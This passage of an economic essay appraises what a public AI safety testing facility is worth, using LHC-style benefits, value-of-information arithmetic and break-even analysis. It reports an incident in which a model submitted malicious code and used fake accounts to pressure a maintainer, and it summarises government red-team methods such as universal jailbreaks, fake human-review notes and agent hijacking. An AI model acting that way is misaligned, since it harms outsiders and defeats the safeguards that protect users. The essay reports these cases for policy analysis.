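The best parallel between the two kinds of facility is free software. AISI released its evaluation package, Inspect, in May 2024. Like the LHC's ROOT and GEANT4, Inspect began as a tool for in-house research and then spread to outside users. If the illustrative facility's software has 5,000 outside users, and each would otherwise have paid €1,500 a year for a commercial product (the price used in the LHC appraisal), the benefit is €7.5 million a year.

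Nobody seems to know how many people use Inspect. The pepy.tech page *inspect-ai* records more than 115 million downloads in total and 3.7 million in 30 days, but these include downloads by automated systems, which may download the package again for every test they run. If 5,000 people had made all the downloads in those 30 days, each would have downloaded the package more than 700 times.

The number of contributors is a better guide to interest. The AI Security Institute counted over 50 in late 2024, including people at other safety institutes and AI companies. Its *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* later put the number above 240. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and its maintainers list the American government's centre and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, among its users on the funding site Manifund. Most users of free software never contribute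 to it, so a total of a few thousand users is believable, though still a guess.

The price of €1,500 is also a guess. For ROOT, the LHC's appraisers could at least look at the licences of competing products. The maintainers of Inspect say the usual alternative to its ready-made evaluations is unmaintained research code, which is free to download but may take a lot of time to repair. An analyst could instead estimate what other organisations would have spent to build something similar, as the LHC's appraisers did for GEANT4. There is some evidence of such savings. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own framework, citing features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR has built its evaluation platform on top of Inspect.

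Suppose 30 organisations each avoided a year's work by two engineers, at €150,000 per engineer. They would save €9 million, slightly more than the €7.5 million above, but only once, with smaller savings on maintenance in later years. Analysts using these two methods could agree about who uses the software and still reach very different totals over a decade.

The facility's budget also leaves out the time that outside contributors spend improving the package, whether their own or their employers'. An appraisal of Inspect could assign smaller savings to organisations that contribute, as the LHC appraisal did for GEANT4, or more simply count the time as a cost.

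### Suppliers

CERN's suppliers learned from building things like unusual magnets, and that knowledge earned them an estimated €39 in profit for every €100 of high-tech orders. The effect should be strongest when the laboratory and the firm design a product together.

Apart from staff time, a safety facility's main purchase will probably be standard computing. The chip designer sells the same product to thousands of customers and learns almost nothing from one more order. Often the facility will not place the order itself. AISI, for example, uses shared national machines. According to the National Audit Office, the government expects to spend up to £750 million building the next national supercomputer and running it for five years. If the manufacturer learns anything from building it, that benefit should be counted in the supercomputer's appraisal rather than the facility's.

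An analyst who applied CERN's five-point grading scale mechanically could still estimate a large benefit. CERN counted purchase categories with an average grade of 3 or more as high-tech. Grade 3 covers products that are mostly off the shelf but usually high-tech and in need of careful specification, which is a fair description of a computing cluster for AI. If the illustrative facility spent €30 million a year on computing, grade 3 would give a benefit of €11.8 million and grade 2 would give zero. Zero is much closer to the truth, because the grades were only a proxy for how much suppliers learn, and they would learn very little from supplying this facility.

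Specialist contractors are a possible exception. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes an exercise in which AISI and Grey Swan, an AI security company, found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. A firm could well learn things from such work that it can sell elsewhere. If the illustrative facility spent €5 million a year on contracts for such work and CERN's ratios held, the benefit would be about €2 million.

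The AI developers learn too. AISI's tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new "universal jailbreaks", which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any request. This may be the closest parallel to a physicist and an engineer designing a magnet together. But an analyst could price this learning only by valuing what the tests found, and the method's main advantage was supposed to be avoiding that step. The illustrative calculation therefore includes no benefit to suppliers.

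### Papers and outreach

The example leaves papers out. Even at the LHC, their influence on other scientists' work was worth only about 2% of cost, and at that rate the illustrative facility would gain about €2 million a year. AISI does publish research, and Beaumont reports its first paper in *Science*, a study of how AI systems persuade people, with more than 76,000 participants. But a citation count would miss the confidential reports that AISI sends to developers and ministers. The method also values a citing paper at its author's pay, so a citation by a highly paid researcher at an AI company would count for more than the same citation by a doctoral student.

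Most of the LHC's outreach benefit came from visitors, but a testing centre has little for visitors to see and good reasons not to admit them. It can still reach readers through publications such as AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes what AISI learned about the abilities of AI systems from two years of testing. The illustrative facility is credited with €1 million a year in outreach benefit. At the LHC appraisal's central value of €17 an hour, this equals about 1.8 million people each spending two minutes on news of its work. That audience would be large for a technical report but fairly small for a year of press coverage.

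### A gap of €64 million

| LHC benefit | Assumption for the illustrative facility | Value of one year's work (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 trainees, 11.8% premium for 40 years | 27.3 |
| Software | 5,000 outside users at €1,500 each | 7.5 |
| Outreach | About 1.8 million people, two minutes each | 1.0 |
| Suppliers | Standard computing, no learning | 0 |
| Papers | Left out | 0 |
| Total benefits | | 35.8 |
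| Cost | | 100 |
| Gap | | 64.2 |

The facility's benefits cover about 36% of its cost. The LHC's covered about 98% on the same basis, without existence value. Adding the possible €2 million for contractors and €2 million for papers would still leave a shortfall of about €60 million.

Closing the gap would take large changes in the assumptions. With everything else unchanged, the facility would need about 335 trainees a year instead of 100, or a salary premium of about 40%. Software alone could close the gap if it had about 48,000 outside users. That is conceivable, since the LHC appraisal forecast 55,000 outside users of ROOT by 2025. But ROOT analyses data of any kind and had a large following in finance, while Inspect is useful only to people who evaluate AI systems.

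A gap of €64 million means that the facility's findings, together with whatever non-users would pay, must be worth at least €64 million a year to justify its cost. A minister might think that easily achieved, but the method can't be used to judge this because it excludes the work the government created the facility to do. If the staff stopped testing models and spent the year teaching and maintaining software, the benefits in the table would stay the same or might even rise.

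### Cancelling salaries against papers

The LHC appraisal also cancels scientists' pay against the value of their papers, and this rule has a much larger effect here than any of the benefits. Suppose research salaries make up half of the illustrative facility's €100 million budget. The rule removes them from the costs, leaving €50 million to set against benefits of €36 million. This accounting change alone cuts the gap from €64 million to €14 million.

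The rule has a respectable defence. Papers have no market price, so the rule values them at their marginal cost, the cost of producing one more. Florio and colleagues add that the average number of papers per researcher per year is stable in each field. If so, one more paper costs about as much as the average paper, and the total value of the papers equals the total pay of the people who wrote them. National statisticians similarly value much of a government's output at its production cost.

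The LHC's finances further support the rule that researchers' output is worth their pay, but a safety facility would lack this support. Universities and laboratories in almost fifty countries pay physicists to work on the LHC experiments, and each could assign them to something else. The fact that so many separate employers keep paying is some evidence that they think the work is worth the money. At a national safety facility, a single government pays nearly all the salaries, and the same government wants to know whether they are worth paying. Applying the rule there would assume, for half the budget, what the analysis is meant to find out.

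The rule also makes some odd spending decisions look free or even beneficial. If the government raised research pay by a fifth to compete with AI companies, the budget and the assumed value of the papers would both rise by €10 million, and the gap would stay at €14 million. If the facility instead moved €10 million from computing to salaries, the gap would shrink to €4 million, even if that left the new researchers without the computers they needed for their tests. The facility would break even once salaries reached about 64% of the budget, even with the same number of trainees, software users and readers.

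The potential for this was smaller at CERN because scientific staff made up only 19% of its personnel in 1993 and 32% in 2013, and because the collider and its detectors, which have no equivalent at a safety facility, were enormously expensive.

The facility's researchers also spend most of their time on work other than papers. They run confidential tests, brief officials, write software and supervise trainees. Cancelling their whole pay against papers leaves no salary cost for the software and training in the table, although the same salaries paid for them. The method would also require an implausible number of papers. At the CHF 12,876 per paper used in the appraisal of the LHC's upgrade, and taking a franc as roughly a euro, €50 million would correspond to nearly 3,900 papers a year. Even at ten times that figure per paper, the facility would have to publish more than one paper a day.

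A narrower version of the rule would cancel only the pay for time that researchers spend on papers. If that were a fifth of their time, costs would fall by €10 million and the gap would be €54 million. The other €40 million of research pay would still count as a cost, but the work it pays for, mostly testing, would still add nothing to the benefits.

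## The case for valuing what the facility finds out

A testing centre exists to inform decisions. Economists normally value information used in decisions by comparing how a decision turns out, on average, with and without it, and they call the difference the *value of information*. On this view, the collider method is wrong to count most of an AI safety facility's findings as worth zero.

### Quasi-option value

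Quasi-option value, which the LHC appraisal set at zero, originally had a narrower meaning. Arrow and Fisher introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), where they asked whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what the land will be worth if it stays wild. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years (the figures are invented and ignore discounting). A dam built now brings €10 million in the first ten years and €40 million after that, for a total of €50 million. A dam built later brings only the €40 million. If the valley stays wild, it will turn out after ten years to be worth either €80 million or nothing, with equal chances, so €40 million on average. An analyst who compares that average with the €50 million from building now will recommend building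 now.

But suppose the government will know in ten years what the valley is worth. It can then keep the valley if the valley is worth €80 million and build the dam if the valley is worth nothing, for an average of €60 million. Waiting is now worth €10 million more than building immediately. The quasi-option value is €20 million, the difference between the value of waiting when the government expects to learn (€60 million) and when it doesn't (€40 million).

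According to an OECD chapter on the subject, this value requires uncertainty, an irreversible step, and an opportunity to learn more. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, it could build at once and correct any mistake later. If nobody would learn anything from waiting ten years, the government should go ahead with the dam.

In this example the information itself is worth €10 million, less than the quasi-option value of €20 million, because a government without it would build the dam and gain €50 million, while a government with it gains €60 million. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the value of information and quasi-option value are distinct. In an all-or-nothing choice like this one, the value of information is a lower bound on the quasi-option value, but some of his results change if the government can choose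 to develop only part of the land.

The value of information is the more useful of the two for a facility's budget, because the budget buys information. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time whatever anyone decided. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called this "independent learning". A government learns little of what it needs to know about a new AI model this way. Someone has to run the tests, and holding a model back for three months without testing it would teach very little. Some information comes only after release, when millions of people use the model in ways no tester thought of.

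Some releases are also harder to reverse than others. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch the model off, although it cannot undo harm already done. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for downloadable models.

In the valley example, the value can be calculated because the government knows the possible outcomes, their probabilities and what it would do in each case. Florio and colleagues widened the term to cover the unpredictable uses of discoveries, for which this information is missing. They accept that a calculation might be possible in principle for some other research projects. A facility that tests AI models before release is a good candidate.

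The valley example also shows one reason why the economists they cite, Johansson (1995) and Pearce and colleagues (2006), would keep quasi-option value out of the benefits. The €20 million corrects an analysis that ignored learning. Nobody receives it in addition to the benefits of the dam or the wild land, and an analyst who has already valued waiting at €60 million would count it twice by adding it. An analysis of a safety facility carries the same risk of double counting. The value of a test comes from the harm it helps to avoid, so an analyst can include the value of the tests or of the avoided harm, but not both.

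### Known decisions and surprises

Much of a facility's testing informs a decision that someone is about to make anyway, such as whether to release a model, restrict it to selected customers, repair its safeguards first or regulate it. The testers know the possible results in advance, so an analyst can assign each one at least a rough probability.

Other findings come as a surprise. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of AI models when some of them acted against real people outside the test. Its report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI reported no real-world harm. It had set out to measure the models' skill and instead learned something about whether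 they respect the limits they are given.

Nobody could have estimated the chance of this finding beforehand, or named the decision it would affect. Valuing such findings at zero, as the LHC analysis did, is still defensible, since any other figure would be a guess. But now that the behaviour is known, testers can look for it in the next model, and an analyst can estimate what those tests are worth.

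### What a test before release is worth

Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of €10 billion. Holding the model back prevents the loss but costs €300 million, because users go without it and the developer loses sales. These figures are invented, like those for the illustrative facility.

Without a test, the expected loss from release is 2% of €10 billion, or €200 million. This is less than €300 million, so the best choice is to release the model.

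Now suppose the facility has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 20 are dangerous and 980 are safe. The test flags 16 of the dangerous models and 98 of the safe ones, and holding back these 114 models costs €34.2 billion. The four dangerous models it misses cause €40 billion of losses. The total is €74.2 billion, or about €74 million per model. Without a test, the cost is €200 million per model, so the test is worth about €126 million per model.

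The test is valuable because it changes what the decision-maker does. About 14% of flagged models are dangerous, so releasing one has an expected loss of €1.4 billion, far more than the €300 million cost of holding it back. Fewer than 0.5% of models that pass are dangerous, so releasing them is clearly right.

In general, if *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous models that the test catches, *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly flags, *L* the loss and *H* the cost of holding back:

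Value of the test = *p* × *d* × (*L* − *H*) − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *H*

The first part of the formula is the gain from stopping dangerous models, and the second is the cost of false alarms. The formula applies when release would be the best choice without a test. If it gives a negative value, the test is worth zero, because the decision-maker can ignore it.

A test that catches only 20% of dangerous models is worth much less, about €9 million. If it catches fewer than about 15%, it is worth nothing, because fewer than 3% of the models it flags would be dangerous, and releasing a model is still better at that level of risk. A perfect test, which catches every dangerous model and never raises a false alarm, would be worth €194 million.

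One such decision a year would justify the illustrative facility. The €126 million is nearly twice the €64 million gap left by the collider method and exceeds the whole €100 million budget. However, the calculation assumes that the detection rate is 80%, although it tends to fall as models change. It also assumes that nobody drops other precautions because a model has passed, and that whoever receives the warning will act in society's interest.

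The last assumption is especially doubtful when the developer makes the decision. Suppose the developer bears the full €300 million cost of holding the model back, but only a tenth of the €10 billion loss, because most of the harm falls on strangers. If the test flags the model, the developer's expected loss from release is 14% of €1 billion, or about €140 million. This is less than the cost of holding the model back, so the developer will release it anyway, and the test is worth nothing unless a government can intervene or public pressure raises the developer's costs. If the developer heeds half of the test's warnings, the test is worth half as much, about €63 million.

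### What public evaluations have changed

The best-documented changes are repairs. In July 2025 the American center, then called CAISI, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software for a person. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

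AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. Its staff attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the staff attacked again. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports, which led it to change its products, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated methods to get past the safeguards, and developing those methods set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

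Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account. Government testers found that they could get past the company's filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched this flaw. Another attack disguised harmful conversations in code, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response because a patch would have stopped only that method.

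These accounts come from the companies, which benefit from looking cooperative. But they are specific, and a company has little reason to invent stories about outsiders breaking its safeguards. They are good evidence that public testing led to repairs, but weaker evidence of how much harm the repairs prevented. AISI's testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitor and worked with account bans switched off. Criminals have neither advantage, so they might never have found some of the flaws. OpenAI also reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards, which might have caught some of the same flaws.

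Evidence about restrictions on release is harder to interpret. On 9 June 2026, when Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, AISI's red team lead wrote that the team had got malicious answers from it within a few hours and, after two more days of work, had sometimes made it carry out several steps of an attack. Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

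The timing suggests that AISI's finding caused the order, but the finding may have had no effect. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that research from Amazon alarmed the department. The order may also have been a false alarm. Ma (2026) reports that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research said it was not geared towards offensive purposes. If he was right, one harm of the false alarm was that customers around the world could not use Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

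A public evaluation played a part in ending the order. According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted. By then Anthropic had added a new filter, which it admits blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. An appraisal of CAISI's work would have to weigh the benefit of getting the model back sooner against any danger that CAISI missed.

Later that month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to about 20 companies at the US government's request while testing continued. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) mentions concern about the latest models' hacking abilities but no particular test result, so it is unclear whether an evaluation caused the restriction. OpenAI complained that this kind of process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer networks. *ChatGPT creator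 to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the wider release was due on 9 July. A two-week delay probably does much less harm than one of several months, so the harm from holding a model back depends heavily on how fast the testers work.

The same Axios report describes an executive order that gave the administration until August to set up a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. Officials would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A test result is likely to be worth more if it determines a model's legal status than if the developer can ignore it.

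In other cases, a public evaluation had little or no effect on the release. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak that defeated its safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version, and OpenAI released the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that companies have no obligation to listen to the evaluators. The test probably improved the safeguards, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of how much.

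Sometimes AISI cannot test a model because the developer does not give it access. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time. Later in September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. However accurate AISI's tests are, they cannot inform the release of a model it cannot access. If this continues, it could reduce the value of AISI's work much more than a budget cut would.

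Developers sometimes hold models back. OpenAI halted a release in September 2026 after a model fell short in safety tests, a decision that several researchers welcomed in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. In November, Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against hacking, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). These decisions show that holding a model back is a realistic option, but they are not evidence for the value of public testing, because they were the companies' own.

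None of these cases shows a public evaluation stopping a release by itself. The worked example is therefore a less accurate description of what facilities do, but their tests aren't necessarily less valuable, because repairs can be much cheaper than delays. Suppose that each flag leads to a repair that costs €20 million and removes any danger. The test that catches 80% of dangerous models is then worth about €158 million, and the one that catches 20% is worth about €38 million instead of €9 million. If the repair works only half the time and the developer releases the model either way, the better test is worth about €78 million. Checking that a repair has worked can therefore be worth as much as finding the flaw, but AISI was unable to check this for GPT-5.5.

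### The objection that the probabilities are invented

A sceptic can object that the arithmetic rests on made-up numbers. Nobody has observed enough dangerous models to know that 2% of models are dangerous, and an analyst who wanted a larger budget could choose 3%.

Part of the answer is that a decision-maker can't avoid judging how likely the model is to be dangerous. If holding it back costs €300 million and the possible loss is €10 billion, releasing it makes sense only if the chance of danger is below 3%. An official who approves the release has in effect judged that the chance is that low, even if nobody records an estimate. Recording one at least lets other people disagree with it.

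An analyst can also check how much the answer depends on the number. With the other assumptions unchanged, the value of the 80% test is:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Best choice without a test | Value of the test (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 0 |
| 0.5% | Release | 9 |
| 1% | Release | 48 |
| 2% | Release | 126 |
| 3% | Either | 204 |
| 5% | Hold back | 160 |
| 10% | Hold back | 49 |
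| 20% | Hold back | 0 |

The test is worth more than €100 million if the chance that the model is unsafe is between about 1.7% and 7.7%. Plenty of informed people would put the chance outside that range. The test is most valuable when the choice between releasing the model and holding it back is closest. It is no use to someone who thinks the model is almost certainly safe, or to someone so worried that they would hold the model back even if it passed.

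Disagreement between experts can therefore be a reason to test. Suppose one adviser puts the chance at 0.1% and another at 20%. Each should think the test worthless, but a minister who trusts them equally would estimate the chance at about 10%, which makes the test worth about €48 million.

Some of the numbers can also be measured. A developer could plant known weaknesses in a model's safeguards without telling the testers and count how many they find. Testers could also record their false alarms. Both exercises would replace some of the guesswork with data, although they would not show how well a test detects a danger nobody has thought of. The LHC appraisal also relied partly on expert judgement for the ranges in its simulation, but most of those judgements concerned things people can observe, such as salaries and sales. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate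 the 2%.

The size of the loss is at least as uncertain as its probability, and a larger loss does not always make a test more valuable. If a dangerous model would cause €1 billion of harm instead of €10 billion, a test that catches 80% of dangerous models is worth nothing, because even a flagged model is worth releasing. The same test is also worth nothing if the harm would be €100 billion, because even a model that passes is too risky to release. At that level of harm, the test would have to catch more than about 87% of dangerous models to be useful, and its value would come from allowing safe models to be released.

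## The case for starting from the harm avoided

A test has value only if someone acts on the result, so estimating that value means guessing what developers and officials will do. Two other methods focus on the harm that AI may cause. One puts a price on the risk to people's lives and works out how much a country should spend to reduce it. The other, break-even analysis, works out how much harm a facility would have to prevent to justify its cost.

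### The price of a small risk of death

Governments already put money values on safety. A transport department deciding whether to rebuild a dangerous junction can't know whose life the work would save, so it values a small reduction in risk for everyone who drives there. If 100,000 drivers would each pay €100 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay €10 million for a change that prevents one death on average. Economists call this sum the *value of a statistical life*. They estimate it largely from how people treat small risks, such as the extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs.

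In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied the same reasoning to the chance that AI will kill everyone. American agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. The comparison is only suggestive because, as Jones admits, there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount.

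Extrapolating from small risks to large ones is a weak point. Someone who would pay €100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death could not pay €10 million to avoid certain death, and even at a 1% risk, simple multiplication gives €100,000, which is more than a year's income. Jones's full model partly addresses this by assuming that each further cut in consumption hurts people more than the last.

These sums count only people alive today, whereas many arguments for spending on catastrophes rely on the enormous number of people who might live in future centuries. Jones notes that Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley also think this reliance is unnecessary, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify large spending for the sake of the present population alone. Giving full weight to trillions of possible lives would also require a government to impose extreme hardship on today's voters for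 a minuscule cut in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept that. A government that counts only living citizens has a reason to stop spending once the next cut in risk costs more than those citizens would pay for it.

### How Jones sets a budget

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, and no budget is likely to do that. Jones therefore assumes a particular relation between spending and risk. With total spending *G* measured in years of GDP, it can be written as:

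Remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)ᴳ

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one full year's GDP would remove. Jones's central values are 1% for δ₀ and one half for both φ and ξ, and the danger comes once, after ten years. Spending cannot remove half of the 1% risk. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the rest, which leaves a total risk of 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP leaves 0.625%.

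Each further dollar removes less risk than the one before, and it hurts more because people have less left to live on. The best budget is the one at which the next dollar would cost as much in lost consumption as it gains in safety. Jones puts it at 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, and then changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best budget (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| Central values | 15.8 |
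| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3 |
| Danger comes after 20 years instead of ten | 10.2 |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive today | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The average budget was 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of the runs gave a budget of at least 1%, and 33% gave zero, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

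### Ten years of spending

These budgets look far too large for the benefits in the model. Jones values an average person's remaining life, ten years from now, at about 120 times a year's GDP per person. Removing all of the removable risk, half a percentage point, is therefore worth about 0.6 of a year's GDP, a figure the paper gives. But spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to nearly 1.6 years' GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk, so the country would be paying about four times what the extra safety is worth.

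The March 2025 draft seems to count ten years of the budget's results but only one year of its cost. When the full cost is counted, the budgets Jones gives for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2% are instead the best budgets for risks of 5%, 10% and 20%, respectively. At the central risk of 1%, the best budget is zero. Spending the first 1% of a year's GDP would lower the risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, which is worth about 0.42% of a year's GDP, or 42 cents per dollar spent. With Jones's other central values, the benefits of spending exceed its cost only when the risk is above about 2.4%.

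Large budgets could still be right, but the case for them now depends on a risk well above 1%, the level at which the corrected model recommends spending nothing. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those levels the model still recommends spending 8.3% or 15.8% of GDP, although the survey did not limit its questions to the next ten years. Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance at more than 10% after a departing researcher warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. All of these estimates are personal judgements, and the recommended budget depends heavily on which one an official accepts.

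There is even less evidence about what the money would achieve. No country has spent anything close to a year's GDP on AI safety, so the assumption that this much spending would remove half of the removable risk can't be based on experience. The formula also makes the first hundred million dollars barely more effective per dollar than the first hundred billion. If researchers do the most promising work first, early spending will achieve much more than the formula implies, and a modest budget could be worthwhile even at a risk of 1%. This matters a great deal for a single facility, whose budget is tiny compared with anything in the model.

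### Break-even analysis

An analyst who distrusts such figures can use break-even analysis, which doesn't require an estimate of what the project will achieve. It takes the cost as given and calculates how large the benefit would have to be to cover it. Readers can then judge whether a benefit of that size is plausible.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has used this approach for AI. In October 2025 it published *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger. RAND describes the report as a way of considering "what must be true" for the benefits of preventing, limiting and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) writes that the report's scenarios drew on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, and that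 their costs ranged from millions of dollars to billions or more. In March 2026 RAND followed this with a break-even study of whether a major national investment in research on AI trustworthiness could be worth its cost under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

For the illustrative facility, the amount to cover is the €64 million a year that remains after counting its trainees, software and outreach. A stricter analyst might ignore those benefits and require the harm avoided to cover the whole €100 million. The losses in this table are invented:

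| Yearly losses from AI without the facility | Cut needed to cover the €64 million gap | Cut needed to cover the whole budget |
|---|---|---|
| €1 billion | 6.4% | 10% |
| €10 billion | 0.64% | 1% |
| €100 billion | 0.064% | 0.1% |

The same calculation works for deaths. In a country of 50 million people that values a statistical life at €10 million, a year's work covers the gap if it lowers each person's risk of death by about 1 in 8 million, which avoids about six deaths on average. To cover the whole budget, it would have to lower the risk by 1 in 5 million, which avoids ten deaths on average.

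Whether a risk reduction of 1 in 8 million is large depends on the initial risk. At Jones's 1%, the facility has to remove about one part in 78,000 of the danger. If AI has only a one-in-a-million chance of killing any given person, the facility has to remove about an eighth, which is a lot to expect of one testing centre. A government using break-even analysis therefore still has to judge how large the risk from AI is, but the analysis shows roughly where disagreement about it starts to matter. An official who puts the risk at 0.1% and a colleague who puts it at 10% could both find the facility worth funding.

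The loss figure also needs a source, and American insurers might provide one. The federal government has for years required them to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would work from a described event, so they would not need to wait for a real one. Their figures would improve the estimate of the loss if a disaster happens, but they would not help estimate its probability and would leave out uninsured losses.

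A testing facility can also affect only some of the losses. The incidents Jackson lists include AI agents deleting companies' code, leaks of sensitive information, and AI tools disrupting commercial platforms. Jackson argues that resilience to such incidents depends less on how developers build models than on how companies and public bodies use them. If only a tenth of the €10 billion comes from dangers the facility tests for, it must cut those losses by 6.4% to cover the gap.

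Nobody could check afterwards whether the facility had succeeded. Yearly losses from AI would probably rise or fall by much more than 0.64% for other reasons, and six deaths a year would be too few to detect in the mortality figures of a country of 50 million.

### From a national programme to one facility

Jones and the 2026 RAND study both deal with spending on a national scale. For a €100 million facility in a €10 billion national programme, the obvious shortcut is to credit it with 1% of the programme's results.

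Suppose the €10 billion programme prevents €15 billion of losses (again, invented figures). The facility's value is the difference between the losses the programme prevents with it and without it. If other teams would have found most of the same dangers, the programme might still prevent €14.97 billion without the facility, which is then worth €30 million. If the other teams depend on the facility's tests to know which models to work on, the programme might prevent only €14 billion without it, and the facility is worth €1 billion. The shortcut gives €150 million in both cases. Several parts of a programme can be essential in this way, and an analyst who credits each of them with everything that would fail without it will count the same €15 billion several times.

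Jones's model provides another test of the step. At a risk of 1%, the extra safety in the corrected version is worth 42 cents for each dollar of national spending. To break even, the illustrative facility needs 64 cents of safety benefit per euro spent, since its trainees, software and readers account for the other 36. If the facility is as effective as the average early dollar in the model, it covers its cost when the risk is about 1.5% or more.

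That result is based on the assumption that a country's spending is as effective, relative to its GDP, as American spending. But safety research costs no less when a small country pays for it. If €100 million lowers the risk by the same amount wherever it is spent, a country with 50 million people to protect benefits much less than the United States, which has about 340 million. If we treat a euro as equal to a dollar, the return falls from 42 cents to about 6 cents per euro, and the risk would have to be about 10% for the facility to cover its cost.

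Counting everyone in the world has the opposite effect. If all eight billion lives are given the American value, each euro spent brings about €10 of extra safety at a risk of 1%. Governments normally use lower values for life in poorer countries, but even if the average were a tenth of the American value, the return would be about €1. The choice between counting residents and counting everyone therefore matters more than most of the assumptions in Jones's table. It also suggests that countries should share the cost of such facilities, because each gains from the others' work and so has a reason to let the others pay.

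### When extreme losses swamp the calculation

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the small chance of an extreme disaster can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis, a result he called a "dismal theorem". He was writing about climate change, but the argument applies to any danger with few past cases. With so few observations, an analyst cannot rule out very large losses, so their estimated probability falls only slowly as the losses get bigger, a pattern statisticians call a *fat tail*. The harm from a loss also grows faster than the loss itself, because people who have almost nothing left suffer greatly from losing a little more. If the harm grows faster than the probability falls, the expected harm has no upper limit. By this calculation, society should give up almost everything to make the danger slightly smaller.

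A simple example shows part of the mechanism, even without the extra suffering of the very poor. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the size of a yearly AI loss makes it only five times less likely:

| Loss | Yearly chance | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | 10% | €1 billion |
| €100 billion | 2% | €2 billion |
| €1 trillion | 0.4% | €4 billion |
| €10 trillion | 0.08% | €8 billion |
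| €100 trillion | 0.016% | €16 billion |

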